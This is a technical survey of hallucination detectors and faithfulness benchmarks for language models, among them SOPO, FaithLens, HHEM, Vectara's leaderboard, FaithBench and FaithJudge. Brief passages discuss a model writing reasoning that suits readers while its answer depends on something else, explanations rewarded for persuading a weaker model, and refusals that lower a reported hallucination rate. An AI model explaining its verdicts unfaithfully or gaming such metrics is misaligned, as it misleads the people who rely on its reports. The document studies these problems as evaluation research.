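The 4-billion-parameter detector of Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, writes out its reasoning before it lists the unsupported spans. Its main training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at an example and a program gives each attempt a reward. Here the reward is the span F1, or 1 if the model correctly marks nothing. Training then makes an attempt more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the others:

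advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

On a hard example, every attempt may receive zero reward. The advantages are then also zero, and the model learns nothing from the example. Dong and colleagues therefore added a teacher, an 80-billion-parameter model that generates a critique of a failed attempt and a guiding question without giving the answer. The student then tries again, but the reward shrinks with each extra round, which encourages correct first attempts. After training, the student works without the teacher.

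The table gives span F1 on RAGTruth. The two rows for Qwen3-4B show the model that SOPO is built on, trained in simpler ways.

| Detector | Answers | Texts from records | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 55.2 | 48.5 | 51.8 |
| LettuceDetect, 396 million parameters | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised training | 59.5 | 60.5 | 52.3 | 58.7 |
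| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.3 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 60.2 |
| SOPO | 63.9 | 66.0 | 55.7 | 63.3 |

SOPO performs best overall, with most of its advantage on summaries. LettuceDetect is slightly better on answers to questions, with a tenth of SOPO's parameters and no written reasoning, while SOPO writes about 1,700 tokens per attempt. LettuceDetect therefore looks like the better choice for a service that answers questions from retrieved passages.

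Dong and colleagues also ran SOPO on LLM-AggreFact, where its balanced accuracy was 75.9%, close to that of FactCG and HalluGuard. This suggests that a span detector can also work as an ordinary checker, although one of LLM-AggreFact's datasets comes from RAGTruth and so was not entirely new to SOPO.

GPT-5's low score is mostly due to low precision. It found 71.1% of the text that annotators had marked, more than SOPO did, but only 30.7% of the text it marked matched theirs. Some of the extra text it marked probably does contain errors. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that when two annotators rechecked 408 of the responses, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. A detector trained on the original labels learns what the original annotators tended to leave unmarked, but a prompted model doesn't have that information.

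The main weakness of this line of work is its dependence on one dataset. According to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth is the only public collection of retrieval-based responses in which people have marked errors finely enough to test detectors word by word. LettuceDetect's training and test responses therefore come from the same six models doing the same tasks. *RAGognizer* (2026) found that the larger LettuceDetect's AUC for single tokens was 95.6 on RAGTruth's questions but only 69.0 and 61.0 on two other datasets, where guessing would give 50. *RAGognizer* presents a competing detector trained on the dataset with the lowest score, so the comparison favours its own model, but this is unlikely to fully explain such a large fall. LettuceDetect's later versions cover seven languages, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Icelandic and Danish. It trains on errors written by a language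 model, so the doubts about synthetic data apply here too.

### Pointing to the evidence

If a checker highlights "2021" as an error, the user still has to find the right year in the source. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents a detector that also points to the matching source words. It hides each word of the answer in turn and looks for the source word that best fits the gap. A good match suggests that the source supports the hidden word and shows where. If the match is poor, the detector marks the word as unsupported. Training raises the match scores for supported spans and lowers them for unsupported ones. Nobody has to label which source words correspond to which answer words, which would be slow and expensive.

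This detector found 82.7% of the unsupported text in answers to questions, compared with 62.1% for LettuceDetect, but its precision was only 40.9%. One author then inspected 700 words by hand. For 77% of the supported words, the best match was either the evidence or a word in a relevant sentence. But the detector missed 32 of the 41 words that contradicted the source. This weakness is probably inherent in the method, because a contradiction often replaces a word with another of the same kind, such as 2019 with 2021, and the source has a word of that kind for the gap to match.

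RT4CHART finds evidence by prompting a language model. It splits the answer into claims and judges each one against overlapping chunks of the source, then against the whole source, using the earlier verdict as a hint. In Yu and colleagues' example, the claim is that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. The conditions are spread over several sentences of the source, and no single chunk contains them all, so the claim passes only when the model reads the full text. RT4CHART returns the relevant source sentences with each verdict and distinguishes claims that the source contradicts from claims it doesn't mention, which most checkers don't do.

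This method takes many more model calls than a token classifier. The example has five claims and three chunks, so it needs 15 judgements on chunks and five on the full text. On the 408 responses with the new labels, Yu and colleagues report a response F1 of 77.6, against 42.4 for the best method they compared it with. Its span F1 on their own relabelled version of the full test set is 47.5, so finding the failing claim is evidently easier than matching the exact words a person would highlight.

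### Checkers that write out their reasoning

Marked words don't explain why the source fails to support them, so several checkers write a rationale. Lynx, which the company Patronus AI released in 2024, is a Llama 3 model trained to take a question, a document and an answer, and to give a pass or fail verdict with its reasoning. IBM's Granite Guardian models screen prompts and responses for a range of risks, including answers that the retrieved text doesn't support. Later versions can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

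ClearCheck can answer with or without reasoning first, and Seo and colleagues report the same macro F1 of 83.8 either way. Reasoning made little difference even on HoVer and CoverBench, whose claims seem to need it most.

Training on written reasoning may still have helped. When Seo and colleagues trained the model only on direct answers, it scored 80.9, about three points below ClearCheck's score when answering directly. If that difference holds up in repeated runs, a developer could train the model on reasoning and then have it answer directly to save time. Seo and colleagues value leaving the reasoning on because it helps readers spot mistakes.

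### How FaithLens learns to explain

FaithLens writes private reasoning, then a short explanation for the user, then a verdict. Si and colleagues trained it from Llama 3.1 8B on FactCG's public data, which has verdicts but no explanations. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, write reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict for each document-claim pair. Three filters then removed poor examples.

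The label filter keeps only examples where the larger model's verdict matches the dataset's, so that FaithLens doesn't learn fluent arguments for wrong answers.

The explanation filter measures whether the explanation makes the correct verdict easier to predict. It uses perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability that a model gives it. Untrained Llama 3.1 8B reads the document, the claim and the larger model's reasoning, first without the explanation and then with it. An example stays only if

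perplexity of the correct verdict with the explanation < perplexity without it

If the probability rises from 0.70 to 0.80, perplexity falls from 1.43 to 1.25 and the example stays. Any drop in perplexity is enough. The model already has the reasoning in both cases, so the explanation has to add to that reasoning or state its conclusion more clearly.

The diversity filter groups the examples by meaning and takes the most central one from each group. It then adds each candidate example to the prompt as a demonstration and checks whether this lowers the perplexity of the correct verdict for at least half of the central examples. This favors examples that help with many kinds of claim, which isn't quite the same as diversity. An example that helps with only one rare kind of error could fail the test.

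Llama 3.1 8B then learns to imitate the examples that remain, and reinforcement learning follows. For each document and claim, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt earns up to three points:

reward = correct verdict + useful explanation + correct format

An attempt earns the point for a useful explanation if a weaker model, again untrained Llama 3.1 8B, reaches the correct verdict when given the document, the claim and the explanation. Suppose two attempts correctly reject the sentence about Hallam Civil. The first attempt's explanation is that the article dates the fine to 2019, and the weaker model also rejects the claim. The second attempt's explanation is only that some details differ, and the weaker model accepts the claim. The first attempt earns three points and the second earns two, so training favours the specific explanation.

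### What each step contributed

Si and colleagues removed the steps one at a time. The verdict score below is macro F1 averaged over 12 datasets, and the spread is its standard deviation across them. GPT-4.1 rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, and the last column combines these ratings into a score out of 100.

| Version | Verdicts | Spread | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
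| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 56.3 | 10.9 | 71.9 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 79.1 | 6.1 | none |
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 | 90.4 |
| Without any filtering | 81.2 | 6.7 | 82.3 |
| Without the label filter | 83.5 | 5.3 | 86.0 |
| Without the explanation filter | 85.8 | 4.8 | 83.4 |
| Without the diversity filter | 85.0 | 6.4 | 89.3 |
| Without initial imitation | 83.4 | 5.7 | 88.1 |
| Without reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 6.0 | 83.8 |
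| Without the explanation reward | 85.7 | 5.1 | 84.7 |

Filtering matters most, accounting for 5.2 points of the verdict score. It cut the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. More than half of the 5.2 points come from the label filter, which checks one answer against another. The diversity filter has its largest effect on the spread, so it seems to make performance more even.

The steps aimed at explanations have little effect on verdicts. Removing the explanation reward lowers the verdict score by 0.7 points and the explanation score by 5.7. As with ClearCheck, a model can get much better at explaining its verdicts while the verdicts hardly change.

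The 30-point gain over untrained Llama exaggerates the method's benefit, because Llama starts from an unusually low score. The same procedure raised Qwen2.5 7B by 11 points, from 73.9 to 84.9. Si and colleagues acknowledge that producing explanations also makes the checker slower than one of the same size that outputs only a label.

People compared FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's on 120 examples, with a majority vote deciding each comparison.

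| Quality | FaithLens better | Tie | GPT-4o better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 47% | 41% | 12% |
| Helpfulness | 43% | 44% | 13% |
| Readability | 15% | 63% | 23% |

FaithLens's explanations gave more useful detail, while GPT-4o's were slightly easier to read. A stronger model was available for comparison, since GPT-4.1 rated GPT-5.2's explanations at 94.4 and GPT-4o's at 84.1.

A more serious gap is that GPT-4.1 rated only explanations for correct verdicts. Users don't know which verdicts are correct, and a fluent explanation of a wrong one could do more harm than a score alone. The ratings don't measure whether reading the explanations helps or hinders people in catching the checker's mistakes.

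### Persuading a weaker model

Si and colleagues' reward treats an explanation as good if a weaker model reaches the right verdict after reading it. The weaker model is sometimes right without help, so a rewarded explanation may have helped or merely done no harm. The reward can go to an explanation that gives specific evidence, such as "The article dates the fine to 2019", but also to one that only states the verdict, such as "The claim is unsupported", if the weaker model adopts that verdict. The human ratings for informativeness suggest that FaithLens mostly gives real detail, but the reward alone doesn't require it.

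The reward is even weaker evidence of how FaithLens reached its own verdict, because it doesn't test whether a different explanation would have changed that verdict. An attempt can even earn the explanation point with a wrong verdict, as long as the weaker model reaches the right one. FaithLens writes the explanation before the verdict, so the explanation could influence it, but the private reasoning comes before both and may already have determined the verdict. ClearCheck scores the same with and without reasoning, which shows that a checker of this size can often do as well without writing out an argument.

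Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* that a model may write reasoning that suits human readers while its answer depends on something else. They trace the internal computation of the model that wrote the answer. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, also read that model's internal states. Both methods need access to those internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

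Reasoning written to fit a known answer can also be poor training material. Dong and colleagues gave their 80-billion-parameter teacher the correct spans, had it write reasoning that led to them, and trained a student to imitate the result. That student reached a span F1 of 50.1. The same starting model reached 63.3 when trained with SOPO, in which the same teacher gave hints on the student's own attempts. The two training methods differ in other ways too, so the reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap.

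A direct test would be to change the explanation and see whether the verdict changes too, or to delete the sentence that the explanation cites and run the checker again. If FaithLens labels a claim as supported because of one sentence and keeps that label after the sentence is deleted, the explanation wasn't the whole reason for the verdict. Lei and colleagues' deletion test on WiCE already does this for verdicts without explanations.

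For many users, how a checker reached its verdict matters less than whether they can verify it. A reader can check an explanation such as "The article dates the fine to 2019" against the source in seconds. An explanation that names no particular sentence or detail can't be checked this way, so it deserves no more trust than the score it accompanies.

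## HHEM and the Vectara hallucination leaderboard

A company choosing between language models wants to know how often each one adds things that aren't in the source, which requires checking thousands of outputs. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation as a service, publishes a widely used ranking called the Hallucination Leaderboard. It orders more than 100 language models by the share of their summaries rejected by Vectara's own checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). HHEM is named after Simon Hughes, who led its development.

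### From HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.3

Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* launched HHEM-1.0 and the leaderboard together in November 2023. The downloadable model has 184 million parameters. According to Vectara's model card, it starts from base-size DeBERTa, the model family that LIM-RA also uses. Vectara trained it on entailment data and then on FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS. Vectara describes these three in the card as summarisation datasets, but FEVER and VitaminC come from fact verification, and PAWS consists of paraphrases.

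HHEM-1.0 takes the source and the output as a pair and returns a score between 0 and 1, with a suggested threshold of 0.5. The source has to come first because the score measures whether it supports the output. In one of the model card's examples, the source describes a person on a horse jumping over a broken-down airplane. This supports the claim that a person is outdoors on a horse, with a score of 0.996, but that claim doesn't support the source.

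An article and its summary must together fit into 512 tokens, a tight limit for the leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written almost entirely by current and former Vectara staff, reports that a quarter of the leaderboard's original articles were longer than 424 words. With a summary of typical length added, those articles would have exceeded the limit.

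In Vectara's own tests, HHEM-1.0 reached a balanced accuracy of 76.4% on the SummaC datasets, compared with 74.5% for AlignScore and 73.9% for TrueTeacher, a model with 11 billion parameters. Vectara says it ran all the models itself because it couldn't reproduce AlignScore's much higher published results on these datasets.

HHEM-2.0 followed in April 2024 as part of Vectara's paid service. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that it is more accurate, has no fixed length limit, and supports French and German as well as English. Vectara advertises version 2 as calibrated, meaning its scores should match the actual share of supported outputs. Vectara released HHEM-2.1 later that year in a commercial version and a free one called HHEM-2.1-Open.

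The open model is small even for a checker. Familiar Tools' *HHEM-2.1-Open (ONNX)*, a conversion to the ONNX file format, describes it as Flan-T5-base with about 110 million parameters and a classification layer on top. The input is a short prompt, reproduced in Vectara's *hallucination_evaluation_model*, with the question of whether a hypothesis is true given a premise, followed by the two texts. The classification layer turns the model's internal state at the first position into a score, so the model does not write an answer. Vectara distributes the weights as a 439 MB file under a licence that permits commercial use, and the model runs on an ordinary desktop processor.

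Vectara illustrates the progress since version 1 with a passage about the film *Boyhood* that doesn't name its director or writers. A summary of the passage adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. HHEM-1.0 gave this summary 0.98 and HHEM-2.1 gave it 0.26.

Vectara also reports that HHEM-2.1 beat GPT-4 at detecting errors in RAGTruth's summaries and answers, with an F1 more than 30% higher in relative terms. Only RAGAS, which splits the output into claims and uses GPT-4 to check them, could match it, but RAGAS took up to 35 seconds on a long input, compared with 0.6 seconds for HHEM-2.1. The comparison with GPT-4 is probably uneven. Tamber and colleagues disclose that HHEM-2.1-Open was trained on RAGTruth's training set and on other data that they keep confidential. If the commercial version was also trained on RAGTruth, it had the same advantage over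 a prompted model as the span detectors trained on those labels.

The current commercial model is HHEM-2.3, which customers use through Vectara's API. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* says only that the model's base is "a more advanced model" than T5 and has a much longer context window, and that HHEM-2.3 covers 11 languages.

| Version | Base model | Length | Languages | Disclosed training data | Weights |
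|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | DeBERTa, base size | 512 tokens | English | Entailment data, FEVER, VitaminC, PAWS | Public |
| HHEM-2.0 | Undisclosed | No fixed limit | English, French, German | None | Private |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Flan-T5, base size | No fixed limit | English | RAGTruth, the rest confidential | Public |
| HHEM-2.3 | Undisclosed | No fixed limit | 11 | None | Private |

"No fixed limit" means that the model accepts long inputs, but it may not handle them well. T5 was originally trained mostly on short texts, and Vectara found that this sometimes hurts performance on longer ones. The next table shows Vectara's comparison of the two current models on RAGTruth and on TofuEval, a set of summaries of interviews and meetings. The first row gives the share of unsupported summaries that each model detected, and the other rows give balanced accuracy.

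| Test | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth news summaries, share caught | at most 38% | at least 76% |
| Interviews, up to 4,608 characters | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| Interviews, longer | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| Meetings, up to 4,608 characters | 63.4% | 77.9% |
| Meetings, longer | 78.6% | 86.0% |

The open model did worse with longer documents on interviews but much better with them on meetings, so length can't be the whole explanation. The first row, on news summaries, matters more to anyone who uses the open model in place of the paid one. There, the open model missed more than 60% of the errors, and its median score for an unsupported summary was at least 0.64, well within the "supported" range. These figures come from the company that sells the paid model, but the open model's low scores are believable because Tamber and colleagues also measured its balanced accuracy at only 64.4%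 on RAGTruth's summaries.

### How the leaderboard works

Vectara says it sends each article to the language model being tested with the same prompt. Under this prompt, the model must write a concise, factual summary that uses only the passage, stays under 20% of its length and keeps its tone. The model must not infer anything or use its own knowledge. If it can't summarise the passage, it must reply with one set sentence saying so. HHEM then scores each summary against its article, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

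The ban on inference is stricter than the "according to" test, which allows simple steps such as working out George Harrison's age. HHEM checks only whether the source supports the summary, so a summary that broke the ban might well pass.

The leaderboard reports three numbers for each model:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / articles summarised

answer rate = articles summarised / all articles

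average length = mean number of words per summary

The leaderboard reports an answer rate because refusals don't count toward a model's hallucination rate. Suppose a model is given 7,700 articles and refuses to summarize 385 of them, and HHEM rejects 220 of the 7,315 summaries it writes. Its hallucination rate is 3.0% and its answer rate is 95%. If the refused articles were the hardest ones and the model would have hallucinated on all of them, its rate over the full set would have been 7.9%. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

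The first leaderboard handled refusals more fairly. Vectara calculated the 2023 rates only on documents that every model had summarised, so it compared all the models on the same articles. That rule would be hard to keep with over 100 models, since one model that often refuses would remove articles from every model's score.

Longer summaries have more places for errors, so length is useful context for hallucination rates. In the first standings, Google's PaLM-Chat wrote 221 words on average and had a hallucination rate of 27.2%, while the non-chat version of PaLM wrote 36 words on average and had a rate of 12.1%. Given a one-sentence passage on the Bollywood choreographer Veeru Devgan, PaLM-Chat added his relatives, his reputation and a list of films, one of which he didn't direct.

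Like any faithfulness score, the ranking rewards copying. ThePrompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, an early critique, raised this objection, and Tamber and colleagues concede it. The newer prompt's 20% limit prevents a model from copying the whole article, but the model could still copy a few sentences.

### Longer articles and a new order

The original test had about 1,000 documents with a median length of 217 words, and a quarter of them had 42 words or fewer. They came from news outlets and Wikipedia, mostly through existing research datasets. GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate in the first standings at 3.0%, compared with 3.5% for GPT-3.5, 5.1% for Llama 2 70B and 8.5% for Claude 2.

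By August 2025, the top models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and about 1%, according to a copy of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. On 1,000 articles, that is the difference between six rejected summaries and ten, which could easily be chance. This gap is also small compared with the number of errors a checker can miss.

Vectara replaced the articles in late 2025. The new set has 7,731 articles, split almost evenly between simple and complex texts. They range from news stories to a manual for an electronic component and cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a third-party summary of the project, gives their length as 50 to 24,000 words.

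| Standings | Articles | Rates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About 1,000, mostly short | GPT-4 3.0%, Claude 2 8.5%, PaLM-Chat 27.2% |
| August 2025 | Original set | Top models 0.6% to about 1% |
| Late 2025 | 7,731, up to 24,000 words | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 13.6% |
| May 2026 | New set | Finix-S1-32B 1.8%, GPT-5.4 nano 3.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 12.0% |

Hallucination rates rose and differed more between models, as Vectara had intended. More surprisingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, came first, while the newly released Gemini 3 Pro missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which all reason at length before answering, had rates above 10%.

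DEV.co dates the project's last update to 11 May 2026. In those standings, Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B led with a hallucination rate of 1.8%. GPT-5.4 nano was near the top at 3.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was still at 3.3%. CodingFleet lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0% in the May standings and names several newer models that Vectara had not yet tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

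Chance can't explain a gap like the one between 3.3% and 13.6%, because with 7,700 articles, random variation would move either rate by less than one percentage point. One possible cause is that reasoning models add more unsupported material. They may also draw more inferences, some of which the article supports and HHEM wrongly rejects, or they may write more. Vectara doesn't try to separate these possibilities in its announcement, and the rates alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

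The rise in rates is also hard to attribute to the articles alone, because the prompt changed at the same time, and so did the detector, if the leaderboard's own descriptions are right. The August 2025 copy names HHEM-2.1, and the new leaderboard uses HHEM-2.3. (Tamber and colleagues say the old leaderboard ran on HHEM-2.1-Open, which is weaker still.) A detector that catches twice as many errors will report higher rates even for the same summaries.

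Within the new set, hallucination rates are higher for complex articles than for simple ones and tend to rise with length. Vectara expected both patterns, and they are plausible because a long technical text contains more details for a model to get wrong. But it also contains more details for HHEM to check. In Vectara's published comparison, the group of longest documents starts at 4,608 characters, or roughly 800 words, so good results there are weak evidence of how well HHEM works on articles 30 times as long.

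### FaithBench: people label the disputed summaries

Vectara and its academic partners also tested detectors on the leaderboard's own material. For FaithBench, a 2025 dataset, they took summaries by ten language models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They ran several detectors on the summaries, including HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept the 75 articles on which the detectors disagreed most often, leaving 750 summaries for people to label.

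Annotators labeled each problem in a summary "unwanted", "benign" or "questionable". An unwanted hallucination contradicts the article or has no support in it. A benign one is missing from the article but follows from general knowledge, like the year of the London mayoral election in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. Annotators chose "questionable" when they couldn't tell. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the worst label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. This labeled 396 summaries unwanted, 84 benign and 67 questionable, and left 203 free of problems. The share of bad summaries is large because of how the articles were chosen, so it doesn't estimate how often these models go wrong.

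For their main comparison, Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries. They ran each detector once on whole summaries and once on separate claims extracted by Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows balanced accuracy on FaithBench and the average over four datasets, including FaithBench.

| Checker or judge | FaithBench, whole | FaithBench, split | Average, whole | Average, split |
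|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 50.5 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 64.0 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 52.6 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| AlignScore | 50.3 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| MiniCheck, 7B version | 55.7 | 60.1 | 73.5 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 73.0 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8 | 67.4 | 75.0 | 72.1 |

On whole summaries, the small checkers did little better than guessing. HHEM-2.1-Open had a macro F1 of 32.9, while a program that passed every summary would have scored 25.3. HHEM-2.1-Open's two scores imply that it passed about 97% of the good summaries and caught about 8% of the unwanted hallucinations.

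This poor result is partly due to how Vectara chose the articles. It picked ones that detectors disagreed about, and HHEM-2.1-Open was one of those detectors, so the set contains an unusual number of its mistakes. But AlignScore and MiniCheck, which weren't used in the selection, did almost as badly, which suggests that the summaries are difficult for small checkers in general.

Splitting the summaries raised HHEM-2.1-Open's score by 14 points on FaithBench and gave it the highest macro F1 of any method there, 63.7. But on TofuEval's meeting summaries, splitting lowered the same model's balanced accuracy from 69.4% to 60.9%, probably because applying a strict rule to many claims adds false alarms. The leaderboard scores whole summaries. HHEM-2.3 may handle them better than the open model does, but Tamber and colleagues didn't test it.

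The HHEM leaderboard and the human labels, counting all three kinds of hallucination, disagreed about which model was better in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of ten models. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 22. Some disagreement is natural, since the human ranking comes from 75 difficult articles and the leaderboard from about 1,000 mostly ordinary ones. Still, a buyer who chose between two of these models by their rank on the old leaderboard would have contradicted the human labels about a third of the time.

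### FaithJudge: a judge with worked examples

Vectara responded to these results by adding a second leaderboard with a different kind of detector. FaithJudge is a large language model that judges a new summary using human annotations of other summaries of the same article. Its prompt contains the article, the annotated summaries and the new summary. For each annotated summary, the prompt includes the words that people marked, the relevant part of the source and the label.

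Suppose annotators have already marked "in 2021" as an error in one summary of the footbridge article, because the article dates the fine to 2019. When another model makes the same mistake, the judge only has to recognise it from that example. The examples also show the judge what people count as supported, as the worked examples did for Llama 3.1 405B.

To test FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues gave the judge model nine of an article's ten annotated summaries and asked it to assess the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of the 203 good summaries. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with o3-mini's best result of 68.8% without examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with examples. Llama 3.1 8B did no better with examples (60.8%) than without them (60.9%), so a judge has to be fairly capable before it can use them.

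The method also works on RAGTruth, whose annotated responses cover other tasks. The table gives o3-mini's balanced accuracy. The FaithBench row differs from the figures above because benign and questionable summaries count as unsupported here.

| Test set | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries | 65.2 | 77.6 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 80.3 | 84.9 |
| RAGTruth answers | 81.6 | 85.4 |
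| RAGTruth texts from records | 75.1 | 85.1 |

With more examples, the judge caught more errors but also raised slightly more false alarms. It remained unreliable on benign additions, flagging 34 of 84. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models differed from the human ranking on six pairs instead of 16. This comparison favours FaithJudge, because it ranked the models on the same articles that people had labelled, and its prompt included many of those labels.

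Vectara had earlier argued in *HHEM 2.1* against using language models as judges, calling them slow and expensive and warning of an "echo chamber" when one language model grades another. It also suspected that updates to GPT-4 had nearly reversed the balance between its precision and recall on RAGTruth. Tamber and colleagues say Vectara changed its position for the sake of accuracy, because existing detectors, including HHEM, agreed too poorly with people and many of Vectara's customers treat hallucination as a critical problem. Cost is less of an obstacle for a leaderboard than for a live service, because a leaderboard needs only a few hundred judgments per model.

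The concern about an echo chamber is harder to dismiss. Tamber and colleagues had three models use the same annotated examples to judge one another's responses to 511 sources. The table shows how many responses each judge rejected.

| Responses by | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Gemini 2.0 Flash | Judge: Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52 | 31 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 64 | 29 | 94 |
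| Llama 4 Maverick | 105 | 72 | 110 |

No judge ranked itself higher than the other judges did, so there is little sign of favouritism. The order of the models is much more stable across judges than their hallucination rates are. The same 511 responses by o3-mini have a rate of 5.7% if Gemini judges them and 18.4% if Llama does, so rates from different judges shouldn't be compared.

In the published FaithJudge ranking, with o3-mini as judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest hallucination rate at 7.6%, GPT-4o had 15.9% and Llama 3.1 8B had 28.4%. These rates are for difficult material, because the FaithBench articles were picked for disagreement among hallucination detectors, and Tamber and colleagues kept only the RAGTruth sources on which at least one of the original models had made an error. FaithJudge also counts refusals and other invalid responses as hallucinations, so a model can't improve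 its rate by declining hard articles.

FaithJudge can't replace HHEM because it works only on sources for which people have already annotated several outputs, so a company can't use it to check answers to new customer questions. The annotated summaries also come from models of 2023 and 2024, so if a newer model makes a new kind of mistake, the judge has no example of it. Tamber and colleagues therefore present the two leaderboards as complementary.

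### Private articles and a private detector

Vectara published the articles and summaries used in the first leaderboard, so anyone could read a rejected summary and decide whether HHEM was right. The new articles are private. DEV.co says this is to prevent overfitting, in which developers train on the test articles and improve their rank without improving their models. The worry is reasonable, because nobody can tell how much of the fall from 3% to under 1% on the old set was real progress rather than familiarity with the articles, which had been online for two years, many of them in well-known research datasets.

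The drawback is that outsiders have to trust the result, and Vectara isn't a neutral party. It sells HHEM and a product that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by recommending both. High hallucination rates for famous models are good advertising for these products. In 2023 Vectara also planned to build its own summarising models, which would compete with those it ranks. None of this shows that the rates are wrong. Vectara has published unflattering results about its own detector, in FaithBench and in Tamber and colleagues' paper, which a firm bent on protecting its product wouldn't have done.

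The case for keeping the articles secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the detector secret. Keeping HHEM-2.3's weights private doesn't stop developers from tuning their models to score well on it, because anyone can buy access and score as many summaries as they like. Researchers can use the same access to partially audit HHEM-2.3 by running it on public human-labelled datasets, instead of relying on the open model, which misses too many errors to stand in for it.

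Such an audit can't check HHEM's verdicts on the leaderboard's own articles, many of which are longer and more technical than anything in the public datasets. Vectara could close most of that gap without releasing the articles. It could have independent annotators label a few hundred of the new summaries, drawn from models at both ends of the ranking, and publish how often HHEM-2.3 rejects a faithful summary and how often it passes an unfaithful one. If the false alarms were concentrated among the reasoning models, their poor ranks would need another explanation.

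## Human-labelled and synthetic test sets, and the errors in their labels

Testing a checker requires claims with known verdicts, which researchers get in two ways. They can collect text that language models produced in ordinary use and ask people which claims the source supports, or they can insert known errors into text that the source supports.

In use, a checker has to catch natural errors. These are hard to collect because in some kinds of text nine in ten claims are sound, and the errors tend to be subtle enough that careful people disagree about them. Planted errors are plentiful and usually clear, and researchers can choose which kinds to plant. But planting can leave traces in the text, and a checker that detects them can score well without comparing the claim with the source.

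### How LLM-AggreFact was built

*MiniCheck* assembled LLM-AggreFact from ten public datasets in which people had judged claims against documents. It included only claims written by a language model or, in one dataset, by Wikipedia contributors, and left out claims to which someone had added errors. The table shows what counts as a claim in each dataset, the size of the test portion, and the balanced accuracy of two models.

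| Dataset | Claim | Test claims | Unsupported | MiniCheck-FT5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole news summary | 558 | 10% | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summary | 558 | 49% | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| TofuEval, interviews | Summary sentence | 726 | 24% | 73.6 | 71.4 |
| TofuEval, council meetings | Summary sentence | 772 | 19% | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentence | 358 | 69% | 72.2 | 80.4 |
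| REVEAL | Step in a chain of reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 86.2 | 87.8 |
| ClaimVerify | Sentence from a search engine's answer | 1,088 | 27% | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic fact | 1,566 | 76% | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA | Sentence answering an expert's question | 3,702 | 20% | 59.0 | 59.2 |
| LFQA | Sentence from a long answer | 1,911 | 41% | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| Average | | | | 74.7 | 75.3 |

The maintainers of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard later added RAGTruth as the eleventh dataset.

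Several of the original datasets had a label for partial support. *MiniCheck* treats only fully supported sentences as supported, so a long sentence with one doubtful detail gets the same label as one that is entirely made up.

The datasets also differ in where the documents come from. In TofuEval, a model summarised the document, so an unsupported claim is a mistake in reading or writing. In REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, the model wrote first and the evidence came from a later search. About three-quarters of the claims in these two datasets are unsupported, many of them perhaps only because the search missed the right page.

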